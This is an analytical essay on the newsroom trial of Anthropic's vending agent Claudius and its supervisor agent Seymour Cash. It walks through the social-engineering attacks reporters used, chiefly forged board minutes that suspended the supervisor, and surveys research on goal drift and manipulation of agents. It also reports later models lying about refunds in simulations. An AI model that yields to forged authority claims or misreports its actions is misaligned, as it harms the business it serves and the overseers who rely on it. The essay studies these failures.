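Seymour Cash approved eight requests for every one it denied, or about 89% of more than 900 requests. That is a high rate for an agent instructed to be ruthless. Its presence may still have deterred some requests, because the figures don't count favours that Claudius decided not to ask for. But other things also changed during phase two, including the models, the tools and the customers' appetite for haggling, so the drop in discounts can't be attributed entirely to Seymour Cash.

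Backlund described to Latent Space how the approvals came about. Seymour Cash would start out tough about margins. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and ought to get a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to an exception. They would go back and forth until they agreed. Some conversations also drifted away from the shop. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence", and in one exchange they celebrated a session of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Anthropic says more aggressive prompting eventually dealt with the rambling.

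The agent that went to the newsroom as a safeguard had approved most of the exceptions Claudius asked for. Anthropic knew it was an imperfect supervisor, but the description of the agent in Stern's column does not include this.

### Order returns to the newsroom

Stern had access to the agents' private chat and quotes Seymour Cash from the start of the second version. After ending the free promotion, Seymour Cash told Claudius that the next step was to wait for sales and monitor revenue. The new arrangement worked for a while, and Stern writes in The Wall Street Journal that Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special requests.

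She doesn't say how many requests Claudius refused or how long this lasted, though it must have been less than the second version's two weeks. It's also hard to know what caused it, because Claudius got a newer model and a boss at the same time, and nobody ran that model without Seymour Cash for comparison. The better model may explain most of the change.

### The charter and the minutes

Katherine Long, who had earlier coaxed Claudius into its Soviet role, then came back with a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware. The charter of such a company commits it to a social purpose alongside profit, and this one's mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. Long had also made up notes of a board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had voted to suspend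 Seymour Cash's "approval authorities" and to halt all for-profit vending for the time being.

This was a better plan than asking for free snacks. Seymour Cash's job was to refuse bad deals, so Long claimed that its superiors had removed its power to refuse. Barry's invented compliance rule had also relied on authority, but it left the shop's management in place, whereas Long invented a new level of management in the papers.

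However, the papers didn't quite justify free goods, judging by the details Stern gives. A public-benefit corporation is still a for-profit company and can charge for its goods. Suspending the person who approves exceptions doesn't authorize any. Even a halt to for-profit vending could have meant selling at cost, or closing the shop until the board met again. Stern quotes only a few phrases from the documents, and the full text may have been more explicit. If it wasn't, the agents chose the interpretation that cost the shop the most money.

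### Claudius raises the alarm

Claudius suspected at first that the papers were fake. In a message to Seymour Cash, which the Journal printed, it said Long had posted what "appear to be fabricated board meeting notes". It listed the claims in them: a board meeting at noon that day, the suspension of Seymour Cash's authority, an investigation with outside lawyers, and some claim about an unauthorised deployment at the facility. Claudius called this an apparently fraudulent attempt to usurp the chief executive's authority and asked for immediate attention.

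This is a good report because Claudius identified the trick and the likely motive, and went to its supervisor before acting. The message, at least as printed, left out the charter and the halt to for-profit vending, so Seymour Cash was told mainly about a threat to its own position. Nothing published shows whether Seymour Cash could open the PDF itself or had to rely on this summary.

Seymour Cash replied just as firmly, telling Claudius to demand that Long get Rob, Ashley, Caitlin or Joanna to confirm on record that the meeting had happened. If she couldn't, Claudius should publicly call the notes a fabrication. Seymour Cash said its authority stood until someone proved otherwise, and told Claudius not to accept instructions based on the notes without confirmation from an actual board member.

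The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* (2025) reports that both agents accepted the resolution without question, but these messages contradict that.

### Whom Seymour Cash asked

Much of Seymour Cash's reply was sensible. Leaving things as they were while checking the claim would have cost the shop nothing, and a real board could have waited an hour. But its choice of witnesses was a problem. The printed message gives only first names, but Rob is apparently Rob Barry, who had talked the first version into dropping every price to zero, and Joanna is apparently Stern, who was writing a column about the trial. Ashley and Caitlin were presumably colleagues in the same Slack channel. All four therefore seem to have worked with Long and could take free snacks if the vote stood.

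Seymour Cash needed confirmation from only one of the four, and Long had to find that person. If each independently had an even chance of playing along, the chance of at least one confirmation would be 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. Had Seymour Cash required all four to confirm, it would have been about 6%. Real colleagues would have talked to each other, so the second figure is too low, but asking for one confirmation from someone friendly to Long was clearly a weak test.

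Long's notes listed people in the channel as board members, and Seymour Cash asked for confirmation from an "actual board member". The simplest explanation is that it took the names of the people it consulted from the notes. If so, it had already accepted that the shop had a board and that these people sat on it, and it was checking a suspicious document by relying on that same document to decide whom to ask. This is an inference, and the agents may instead have had a genuine list of newsroom contacts, which would surely have included Stern because she stocked the machine.

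Andon Labs would have been a much better source. It operated the shop and would have known whether the business had a board, and its staff didn't stand to get free snacks from the answer. Earlier agents had sometimes turned to the company in a crisis. Andon Labs's August 2025 report describes an agent that held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders. Seymour Cash's printed reply to Claudius mentions neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic.

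### The exchange that nobody has published

Stern's column describes what happened next in one sentence. Seymour Cash went into a "tailspin", talked things through with Claudius and accepted the board coup, after which everything was free again. Neither the column nor Anthropic's report includes the exchange in which Seymour Cash yielded.

The biggest unknown is whether anyone on the list confirmed the meeting. If Barry or Stern told the agents that it had taken place, Seymour Cash followed its own rule, and its mistake was to trust people who were part of the prank. If nobody did, it abandoned a rule it had written shortly before. Stern's wording suggests that nobody confirmed it, because she mentions only a conversation between the two agents. But she summarised the episode in a few lines and could easily have left out a colleague's confirmation.

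It is also unclear which agent gave way first. In the offices, by Backlund's account, Claudius usually argued for leniency and Seymour Cash was persuaded. In the newsroom, Claudius raised the alarm, so at some point either it must have stopped arguing that the notes were a fraud or Seymour Cash must have stopped listening. Long may also have kept pressing Claudius in the main channel while the agents conferred. She had already shown that she was willing to spend hours talking to it.

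### Suspicion without consequences

Whichever of these happened, the agents detected the forgery and still gave way on prices. Claudius was right in its first message, and Seymour Cash responded with a plan that would have protected the shop if Cash had chosen better witnesses and stuck to the plan.

Anthropic's experience in its own offices had pointed to a different weakness. In the company's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* (2025), a speaker says the team had misjudged how bad the agents were at "spotting what was weird". The speaker adds that the better an agent could recognise when something was outside its normal work, the easier it was to keep in its role. The onion contract fits this view, since neither agent saw anything odd about it until an employee stepped in. Claudius did notice something odd about the board papers,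 but the shop stopped charging anyway, so that case fits the view poorly.

One case can't show that Sonnet 4.5 was generally good at catching forgeries. Stern describes the document as very official-looking but obviously AI-generated, and it made the implausible claim that an agent running a snack cabinet was under investigation with outside counsel. A forgery with more modest claims might have raised no alarm. Better detection would have added little in this case, though.

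The agents seem to have had no procedure for keeping prices unchanged when a claim looked fake. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes in phase two was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as researching a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Nothing published describes a similar procedure for claims about who was in charge. A simple rule could have been that no change of management takes effect until Andon Labs confirms it. If the shop's software had enforced that rule, Long could not have made the snacks free even by persuading both agents, whereas she could have tried to argue them out of a rule that existed only in their instructions.

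Seymour Cash needed a way to check the vote that didn't depend on the person claiming it had happened. Telling it never to step down would have been a worse solution. Real boards do suspend chief executives, and Seymour Cash would have been right to accept a genuine vote. An AI system that treats every such order as fraud is more worrying than one that gives away stock. Graham made a related point to CBS News, saying that people would like a model to build them a billion-dollar business but don't want to find that it has "locked you out of the company".

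Andon Labs' August report describes a deployment in which two agents ran daily operations under a third that acted as chief executive. Over several months, the company saw no case of an operations agent overruling or sidestepping the chief executive, and it called the power dynamics surprisingly stable. Claudius also deferred to its superior in the newsroom, reporting the papers to Seymour Cash and asking what to do. But Long presented herself as the messenger of a body above Seymour Cash, a situation that Andon Labs' earlier evidence didn't cover. An agent that reliably obeys its superiors can still act unsafely if it is wrong about who they are.

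### The election of Big Mihir

Claudius had been confused about this before. When Anthropic was preparing to introduce the chief executive, it let Claudius run a vote among employees on what to call the new agent. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name. The colleague next proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Anthropic writes that Claudius then seemed to confuse naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had been elected to the job.

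In Petersson's account on Latent Space, the manipulation was more deliberate. An employee told Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, presented himself as the best candidate and got his friends to vote for him. Petersson also recalls an earlier entry, "Jimmy Apples", whose sponsor persuaded Claudius that he was speaking with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee supported the name. Claudius credited the name with 164,000 votes and called this revolutionary for democracy.

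The two accounts also differ on how Mihir's control ended. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back from the impostor and give it to Seymour Cash, while Petersson says Mihir resigned the next day. Both may be true if the overseers asked him to step aside.

As in the newsroom, Claudius had to judge a vote it couldn't observe, on the word of people who wanted a particular result. In the office, it immediately believed a count of 164,000 votes for Jimmy Apples, whereas in the newsroom it called the notes an apparent fabrication and consulted its supervisor. The difference may be partly due to the model. Seymour Cash was already setting targets for the third quarter of 2025, so the naming vote must have taken place before Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September. Although the newsroom agents were harder to fool, the reporters still got free snacks.

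Project Vend's office shop also had overseers outside the conversation who knew who was supposed to be in charge and could overrule the result. By Anthropic's account, they installed Seymour Cash. Stern doesn't report a similar intervention in the newsroom, where annulling the board vote would have spoiled the test.

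## Which parts of the story are documented and which are framing

The public has never seen the exchange in which Seymour Cash gave way, or many others like it. The Wall Street Journal printed ten chat messages from three weeks of trading and quoted two more in passing. Claudius wrote seven of the ten and Seymour Cash wrote one. Stern wrote the other two, first suggesting beef sticks and then praising Claudius for agreeing. Readers can therefore see some of what the agents wrote, but no complete message from a reporter who was trying to trick them.

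### The sources

Stern's column is the main source. The AI Incident Database hosts a copy with the chat messages, while the copy in To Vima leaves them out. Stern also made a 9-minute, 19-second video for a series that the Journal bills as "creative and humorous".

The video probably supplied some details that aren't in the column. *Anthropic's AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free* (Patterson, 2025), a Dexerto article, cites both the column and the video. Patterson writes that Claudius bought the fish to raise morale and offered to deliver snacks to people's desks. TechEBlog also gives morale as the reason for the fish. If both writers got the morale detail from the video, TechEBlog's "Snack Liberation Day" may come from there too, which would make it better supported than it looks. But retellers also garble details, and the "religious items to mark holidays" that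 Patterson mentions may be no more than the kosher wine.

Anthropic wrote four sentences about the newsroom trial and left the Journal to describe what happened. It also published a chart of Project Vend's profits across all locations. The chart's caption names machines in San Francisco, New York and London but doesn't mention the newsroom, so the chart can't replace the trial's missing financial accounts.

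The two sources also depend on each other. Anthropic relies on Stern for what happened, and Stern must have relied on Anthropic and Andon Labs for technical facts such as which model was running. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers would be.

Stern names only one company employee, Logan Graham. She attributes the theory about the overfull context window to "Anthropic and Andon", without naming a speaker or quoting anyone directly. She quotes only one instruction from the newsroom's system prompt. Neither the Journal nor the two companies appear to have published the full chat logs, the accounts or the rest of that prompt.

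Stern's later work doesn't seem to fill these gaps. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), a summary of a radio interview with her, adds only that Anthropic "lent" the Journal the machine. In her 2026 interview with Semafor, one of the hosts brought up the vending machine, but the conversation moved on to her new company. She published a book in 2026 about using AI throughout the previous year. SuperSummary's detailed summary of the book, *I Am Not a Robot*, covers robotaxis, a humanoid robot and a chatbot boyfriend, but not the vending machine. The book may still mention the trial, but evidently not as one of its main episodes.

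### Sorting the claims

The table below sorts twelve claims by their support. For some, a printed log shows an agent's own words. Stern witnessed others as the person who stocked the kiosk and could read the chats. Some come from the companies, because only they could know. The rest are narrative devices that Stern used to make the story funnier or easier to follow.

| Claim | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
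| Claudius promised staff two hours of free goods | Printed log | The announcement itself |
| Both agents at first treated the board notes as a likely forgery | Printed log | One message from each agent |
| A PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine arrived | Witnessed | Stern received the deliveries |
| Claudius told a colleague it had left cash by the machine | Witnessed in part | Stern found the colleague searching, but doesn't quote Claudius's message |
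| Seymour Cash accepted the board vote | Witnessed | Stern could read the agents' private chat, but printed nothing from this part |
| The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the second on Sonnet 4.5 | Company | Stern gives no source, but Anthropic's account of its two phases agrees |
| An overfull context window may explain the collapse | Company | Anthropic and Andon Labs, in paraphrase |
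| The model had fewer guardrails than the ones Claude's users get | Company | Graham, in paraphrase |
| Claudius's résumé lists "total disregard for profit margins" as a skill | Device | A joke that opens the column |
| The business is "bankrupt" | Device | A line in the same résumé |
| Claudius embraced its "communist roots" | Device | The Soviet past that Long made up |
| Journalists staged a "boardroom coup" | Device | The board that Long made up |

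The printed logs confirm only part of the story. The announcement shows that Claudius promised free snacks on a Monday, but only Stern reports that staff then cleared the shelves. Stern is also the only source for the most important claim about the second version, that Seymour Cash accepted the vote, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

The framing devices have some basis in fact. Long spent hours on her Soviet story and forged the board papers. "Bankrupt" may echo the rule about a balance below zero in Anthropic's San Francisco prompt, but Stern mentions no creditors or insolvency.

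The joke that Claudius disregarded profit margins is harder to reconcile with the rest of the column. Stern writes that Claudius adjusted prices to try to maximise its margins, and that under Seymour Cash it went back to refusing price cuts for a while.

Some of the framing came from the line beneath the column's headline, in which Claudius "gave away a free PlayStation". *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the top of the column, includes this line. Readers had to reach the middle of the column to learn that the Journal had returned the console.

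### What the retellings changed

The column is behind a paywall, so many people know the trial only from retellings. In the Physics Forums thread *How an agentic AI bot managed an office vending machine*, one reader shared Wilkins's Futurism article as a "non gated version of the WSJ story", but it is a different article with its own mistakes.

The bankruptcy joke spread quickly. The Decoder's headline said that the agent "drove itself to bankruptcy", and Slashdot wrote of "financial ruin". The loss was probably a little over $1,000 before the Journal returned the console.

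Slashdot also mixed up the two versions. Its summary gives Claudius "autonomy to make individual purchases up to $80" and then describes the Free-for-All and the PlayStation, although that allowance came only with the second version. The mistake hides the human's part in buying the console and leaves a purchase far above the limit unexplained. One Slashdot commenter said the sale didn't add up, and another joked that Claudius could have bought seven $79 gift cards and combined them.

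The same summary calls the trial an "internal stress test", although it was held in the newsroom to get outside Anthropic. The Boing Boing blog post *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) uses the same phrase. Slashdot and Toohey introduce the trial with sentences that begin with the same 19 words, so they don't count as two sources, since one probably copied the other or both copied a third text.

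Wilkins calls the system "Anthropic's most advanced AI model" in a caption and refers to the "latest version" of Claude in the article, but the first version of the system ran on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The column's structure partly explains the mistake, since it opens with Anthropic's offer of a newer and supposedly smarter version and names Claude 3.7 Sonnet only much later. The error is still serious because it presents the wildest week of the trial, with the PlayStation and the first free snacks, as evidence about the best AI then available. Wilkins also writes that the disaster forced the team to shut the system down after three weeks. Stern says that Andon Labs shut Claudius down, but not that the losses forced it to.

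Both agents were initially suspicious of the board papers, but The Decoder says they accepted them "without question". Slashdot comes closer when it says they accepted the papers "as legitimate", though it also leaves out the suspicion. Wilkins is more accurate, reporting that Seymour Cash "put up a bit of a fight at first". Readers of To Vima's copy could not tell which account was right, because it introduces "an actual conversation between two AI agents" but omits the conversation, and the next sentence describes Seymour Cash as already in a tailspin.

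Patterson's headline describes the machine as turning communist, and *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything* gives much the same account. In the text, Patterson writes more vaguely that staff framed the free snacks as "a compliance or anti-capitalist decision", which conflates Barry's invented rule with Long's role-play. Despite the headline, he dates the loss of more than $1,000 to the end of the first phase, as Stern does, whereas Slashdot presents it as the final result.

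Most of these mistakes make the agents look worse by overstating how good their model was or how freely they could spend, or by understating how suspicious they were. One exception is TechEBlog's claim that Claudius was "even generating a profit" early on, which nothing in Stern's column supports.

### Incident 1313

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, lists the trial as incident 1313. The entry names Anthropic as the developer, and Andon Labs and the Journal as both the deployers and the harmed parties. Its date, 18 December 2025, is the day the column came out, after the trial had ended.

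According to the entry, the system gave goods away, bought unsuitable items and didn't protect its profits. The entry omits that reporters talked the agent into doing this, and that Anthropic had invited them to try. Someone who read only this entry could reasonably conclude that a newspaper had bought an AI product for its snack bar and that the product had broken down.

The OECD entry mentions manipulation, and its title calls the deployments trials. An AI system wrote the text, and the OECD asks readers not to treat it as its official view. According to the entry, the monitor counts the case as an incident rather than just a hazard because the agent's decisions about prices and sales led directly to financial loss, which makes it "realized harm". The entry also treats the agent's failure to resist manipulation as a malfunction.

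There is a good case for the label, because Claudius spent real money at real suppliers and customers took real goods. According to the AI Incident Database, the losses exceeded the initial budget. Anyone planning to deploy a similar agent would also benefit from finding this case in a database, and they might never find it if trackers excluded everything that happened during a test.

On the other hand, the people who ran the trial wanted the agent to fail if it could. Car makers likewise wreck cars in crash tests, which aren't counted as road accidents. The organisers had agreed to take the risk and seem to have borne the loss, while the customers got free snacks. It isn't clear that the trial affected any person who hadn't agreed to it. Counting such tests as harm would also penalise openness, because a company that let outsiders attack its agent and published the results would have more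 recorded incidents than one that did neither.

The crash-test comparison has a limit, because a newsroom isn't a closed track. Claudius offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray. If it had got them and someone had been hurt, Anthropic's invitation to the Journal would have been no excuse. No harm to outsiders has been reported, so the trial belongs in a collection of agent failures but not in a count of the damage AI has done. Entry 1313 could document the failures without misleading anyone if it included a sentence explaining that Anthropic had invited the Journal to run the test.

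### Reporters looking for a story

On Semafor's podcast, host Max Tani described Stern's earlier work, including the vending machine, as "stunt type of stuff" and asked what her new company would do. She replied, "Still stunts." Co-host Ben Smith placed her in a tradition of technology journalism in which "you just try to break everything and have fun with it."

In the same interview, Stern described filming a humanoid robot that struggled with household chores, which left her more excited to tell a story than she had been in about a decade. She said she often found herself cheering the robots on. But in this kind of journalism, a machine that fails entertainingly makes a better story than one that works, and everyone in the Slack channel presumably knew what kind of story Stern was making.

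This affected what happened as well as how Stern told it. Reporters had little reason to ask for crisps and pay for them when they could try for a games console. Once one of them had got something absurd, the others had a reason to try to outdo it. Stern could have vetoed the PlayStation, but she also had a column to write. None of this went against Anthropic's wishes, since the company had come to the newsroom for red teaming. Some Slashdot commenters suspected it had also come for publicity.

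The genre matters most for judging how often the agents failed. Stern describes about half a dozen successful attempts to make them fail, counting the two rounds of free snacks, the odd purchases and the board papers, but she doesn't say how many attempts were unsuccessful. Six successes in 20 attempts would mean the agents failed 30% of the time, while six in 600 would mean 1%, and the column is compatible with either. Nor did anyone put a human shopkeeper in the same position, although, according to SuperSummary, comparing AI with human equivalents was one of Stern's three principles for her year of AI experiments.

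None of this makes the documented failures less real. Stern wanted a good story, but Claudius wrote its own announcement, and the forged papers would have been just as fake if a thief had used them. The genre can, however, draw attention to some kinds of failure and away from others.

A similar trial in 2026 suggests what the newsroom may have missed. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs gave about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune an agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for conference attendees. They also immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused their requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead. But it lost track of several ordinary orders, recorded items as obtained when they weren't, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, so the supplies arrived barely in time.

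People noticed these mistakes because the conference needed the supplies by a fixed date. Nobody at the Journal depended on Claudius. If it forgot an order for Doritos, a reporter might have just gone to another machine, and the column, which already had more striking material such as a live fish, probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

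## Competing explanations of why the agents gave way

Anthropic and Andon Labs have offered four explanations of why Claudius and Seymour Cash gave way, and each would require a different fix. If the context window was too full, the agents need less text in it. If they gave way because they were trained to be helpful, they need different training. If guardrails were missing, Anthropic could add them. If Seymour Cash, the supervisor, failed because it was too similar to Claudius, Anthropic could run it on another model. More than one explanation may be true.

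### A full context window

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window filled up. According to The Wall Street Journal, as the model had more instructions, conversations and history to retain, it could more easily lose track of its goals and guardrails.

New text might have pushed old text out of the context window, so that Claudius no longer had access to its earlier statement that it would never buy a PlayStation. Or the instruction to make a profit might have stayed in the window but had less influence on the next reply, because it was a few lines among many pages of chat. Stern's wording fits the second explanation better.

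Shop agents commonly ran out of room in their context windows, and Anthropic had given its first shopkeeper note-keeping tools for this reason. If the newsroom agents worked the same way, their context windows may have been full for much of the trial, including days when they behaved well.

Nobody has published the limit of the context window used in the newsroom, so it is unclear how quickly it would have filled. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the more than 140 messages in Long's exchange averaged 150 tokens each, they came to about 21,000 tokens. That would fill roughly a fifth of a 100,000-token window, but 70% of the 30,000 tokens that Andon Labs' founders allowed most agents in their simulation.

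If this explanation is right, Claudius should have been strict at first and lax later, and a fresh start should have made it strict again. The first version did buy the PlayStation it had earlier ruled out, and the second version, which presumably started with an almost empty context window, did go back to refusing discounts. But the number of reporters also grew during the first week, and the second version had a better model and a supervisor, so these changes could also explain the pattern.

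The board papers fit this explanation less well. The agents suspected a forgery and defended Seymour Cash's authority, which they wouldn't have done if they had already lost track of their priorities. They may have lost track during the unpublished exchange that followed.

Andon Labs' founders had tested a similar idea ten months before the column came out. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran nine language models through a simulated vending business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to email suppliers, stock the machine and set prices. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The software showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. On average, every model eventually stopped selling, and Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the memory filled up.

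| Model | Mean days until sales stopped | Mean days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input can't alone explain the breakdowns.

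That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Recalculating it from the table without that model gives about 0.81. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that full memories cause breakdowns. A model that sends many messages per simulated day fills its memory and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days, so the two figures would tend to rise and fall together anyway. The gaps between the dates are better evidence. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full.

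Another test by Backlund and Petersson gives more support to the context explanation. They gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse. More text may therefore hurt an agent even if nothing special happens when the context window fills.

The simulation also lacked the main feature of the newsroom trial, customers who could argue. A formula calculated sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. The simulated agents also failed differently, typically by assuming too early that a delivery had arrived and then straying from the task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI. Nearly every reported mistake in the newsroom favoured the customers, which would be odd if Claudius was merely confused. However, the reporters pushed only for mistakes in their favour,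 and they had little reason to write about others.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, separated the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content. They had models manage a simulated investment fund, first towards a temporary goal and then towards their real one, while emails and news articles urged them to keep pursuing the temporary goal. When the researchers replaced the first phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length, the models mostly kept to their real goal much better. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, the models drifted more as the amount of nonsense grew, apparently because they copied the pattern. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

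This suggests that in the newsroom, the content of Claudius's context window mattered more than the amount of text in it. A history of giveaways would have provided a pattern for Claudius to continue, while the same amount of text about deliveries might have had little effect.

Models can also go wrong over several turns when the context window is far from full. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) covers 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when users revealed a task over several turns than when they gave full instructions at once, and models that went wrong didn't recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to models misreading what users want rather than to a lack of ability.

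A medical study comes closer to what Seymour Cash did. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. Spreading the possible answers over several turns reduced accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average. Models that had first declined to choose an answer later switched to wrong suggestions about as often as to right ones, in up to 50% of cases. Seymour Cash also started with a sound refusal and then abandoned it. Clinical questions are presumably short enough to leave most of the context window empty, so a model can abandon a sound refusal without filling its context window.

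### Training to be helpful

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, an agent should give way even in short conversations, its mistakes should favour customers, and appeals to kindness should work well.

Helpfulness would explain the direction of the mistakes, and why Seymour Cash approved most requests for lenient treatment in Anthropic's offices. It fits Barry's fake compliance rule less well, because he apparently appealed to duty rather than kindness. The explanation is also so flexible that it's hard to think of a way Claudius could give in that would be evidence against it, since giving a discount, obeying a rule and respecting a board vote can all count as helpfulness.

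The most direct evidence concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the newsroom's second version. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put it and several other models in the same investment simulation, with instructions to maximise profits. Over 30 steps, messages urged the agents to care about emissions instead, but Sonnet 4.5 stuck to profits. The researchers then replaced these messages with a user message, right after the system prompt, that told the agent to minimise emissions. In ten runs of ten steps each, the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user, though a variant that reasons before answering did better.

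Sonnet 4.5 resisted a long series of hints but obeyed a plain instruction when its context window was almost empty, so a lack of space in the window doesn't easily explain why it gave way. In the newsroom's second version, Claudius similarly refused ordinary haggling for a while, and then the agents gave in to a document that claimed to change their orders.

Menon and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trying to help the user, or may have noticed the test and tried to show flexibility. Their test differed from the newsroom trial because an agent could reasonably have read the user's message as an updated instruction, while a customer in a snack shop has no authority to change the shop's goal.

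Arike and colleagues provide more specific support for Anthropic's explanation. While designing their experiments, they found that messages worked best when they appealed to a model's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. An email about how the agent could help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand, though they give no figures for the difference. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, likewise argues that customers can exploit a helpful style to get unauthorised concessions. Zhang tried 100 attack scripts on five models across ten kinds of customer service, and found that splitting a request into pieces was the most consistently effective technique.

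Whom the model is trying to help also seems to matter. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which language models shopped for human customers. Businesses tried to manipulate the models with tricks including false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals and commands disguised as system instructions. Over five runs, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no susceptibility to any of them.

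So the model accepted Long's invented minutes even though it had ignored invented restaurant awards. In the market, it worked for the shopper and had no reason to please the businesses, while in the newsroom the people it served were also trying to get its stock for free. This fits the helpfulness explanation, but Long could also keep arguing, whereas the businesses had written their tricks into fixed descriptions. Even in the market, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time under some conditions, without waiting to compare others.

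Newer Claude models also make concessions in short negotiations. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained with copies of themselves over groceries for at most six rounds, with 320 trials per model. If a seller would accept $1 and a buyer would pay up to $2, a price of $1.50 would split the gain evenly. When the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 settled at the equivalent of about $1.29. The seller got less than a third of the gain, although in theory its better information should have secured most of it.

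These results show that a bad deal doesn't require a long conversation. But they don't fit the friendly shopkeeper explanation especially well. When the buyer was the informed party, the buyer conceded, so the models weren't simply being nice to customers. A judge model also rated the informed agents as misleading, with scores close to 1 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness).

The same study shows that training can make a model bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and Belle's team trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a seller. This raised its prices by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points. Similar training might have helped the vending machine agent resist the reporters, but it might also have led the agent to cheat them.

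Later Claude models behaved badly towards customers in Andon Labs' simulation. The company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Anthropic presumably trained these models to be helpful too, so such training doesn't always make a model give in easily. But models may not respond to a simulated customer as they would to a colleague who keeps chatting.

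### Fewer guardrails

Graham told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the public Claude. Anthropic says in a footnote to its report that it added no sophisticated new defences against jailbreaks in either phase.

These statements are compatible but not equivalent. Graham said that Claudius had less protection than the public Claude, while the footnote says only that Anthropic added nothing special for the shop. If Claudius had all the public Claude's protections, the footnote would still be true but Graham would be wrong. Neither statement identifies the missing protections, which could be filters around the public chatbot or training that this model lacked.

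Missing guardrails are a doubtful explanation for the giveaways, because the public Claude's guardrails probably wouldn't have prevented them. Protections on public chatbots mostly target dangerous requests, and a request for free crisps isn't dangerous. The guardrails might have made more difference to the stun guns. Their absence also can't explain why the first version refused a PlayStation and later ordered one. Its protections were presumably the same both times, so something else must have changed in between.

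Menon and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. When they ran Sonnet 4.5 with the default settings developers get, it still followed the user over its system prompt. The public chatbot may have further protections, but a shop agent built on the ordinary commercial model could have had the same weakness.

The footnote is more useful for showing what the trial left untested. Nobody tried a newsroom shop with defences designed to stop people like Long, so the trial can't show how well they would work.

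### One model in both jobs

Anthropic writes that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, which it says makes sense because both were the same underlying model. A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose each agent falls for 20% of scams. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If they always fall for the same scams, 20% get past both, the same as with no supervisor.

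A weakness shared by both agents can explain only the second version's failure, since the first version had no supervisor. The onion contract, which neither agent questioned, is a good example of a shared blind spot. But in the newsroom, both agents noticed the forgery. If they shared a weakness there, it was a failure to stick to their judgement under pressure.

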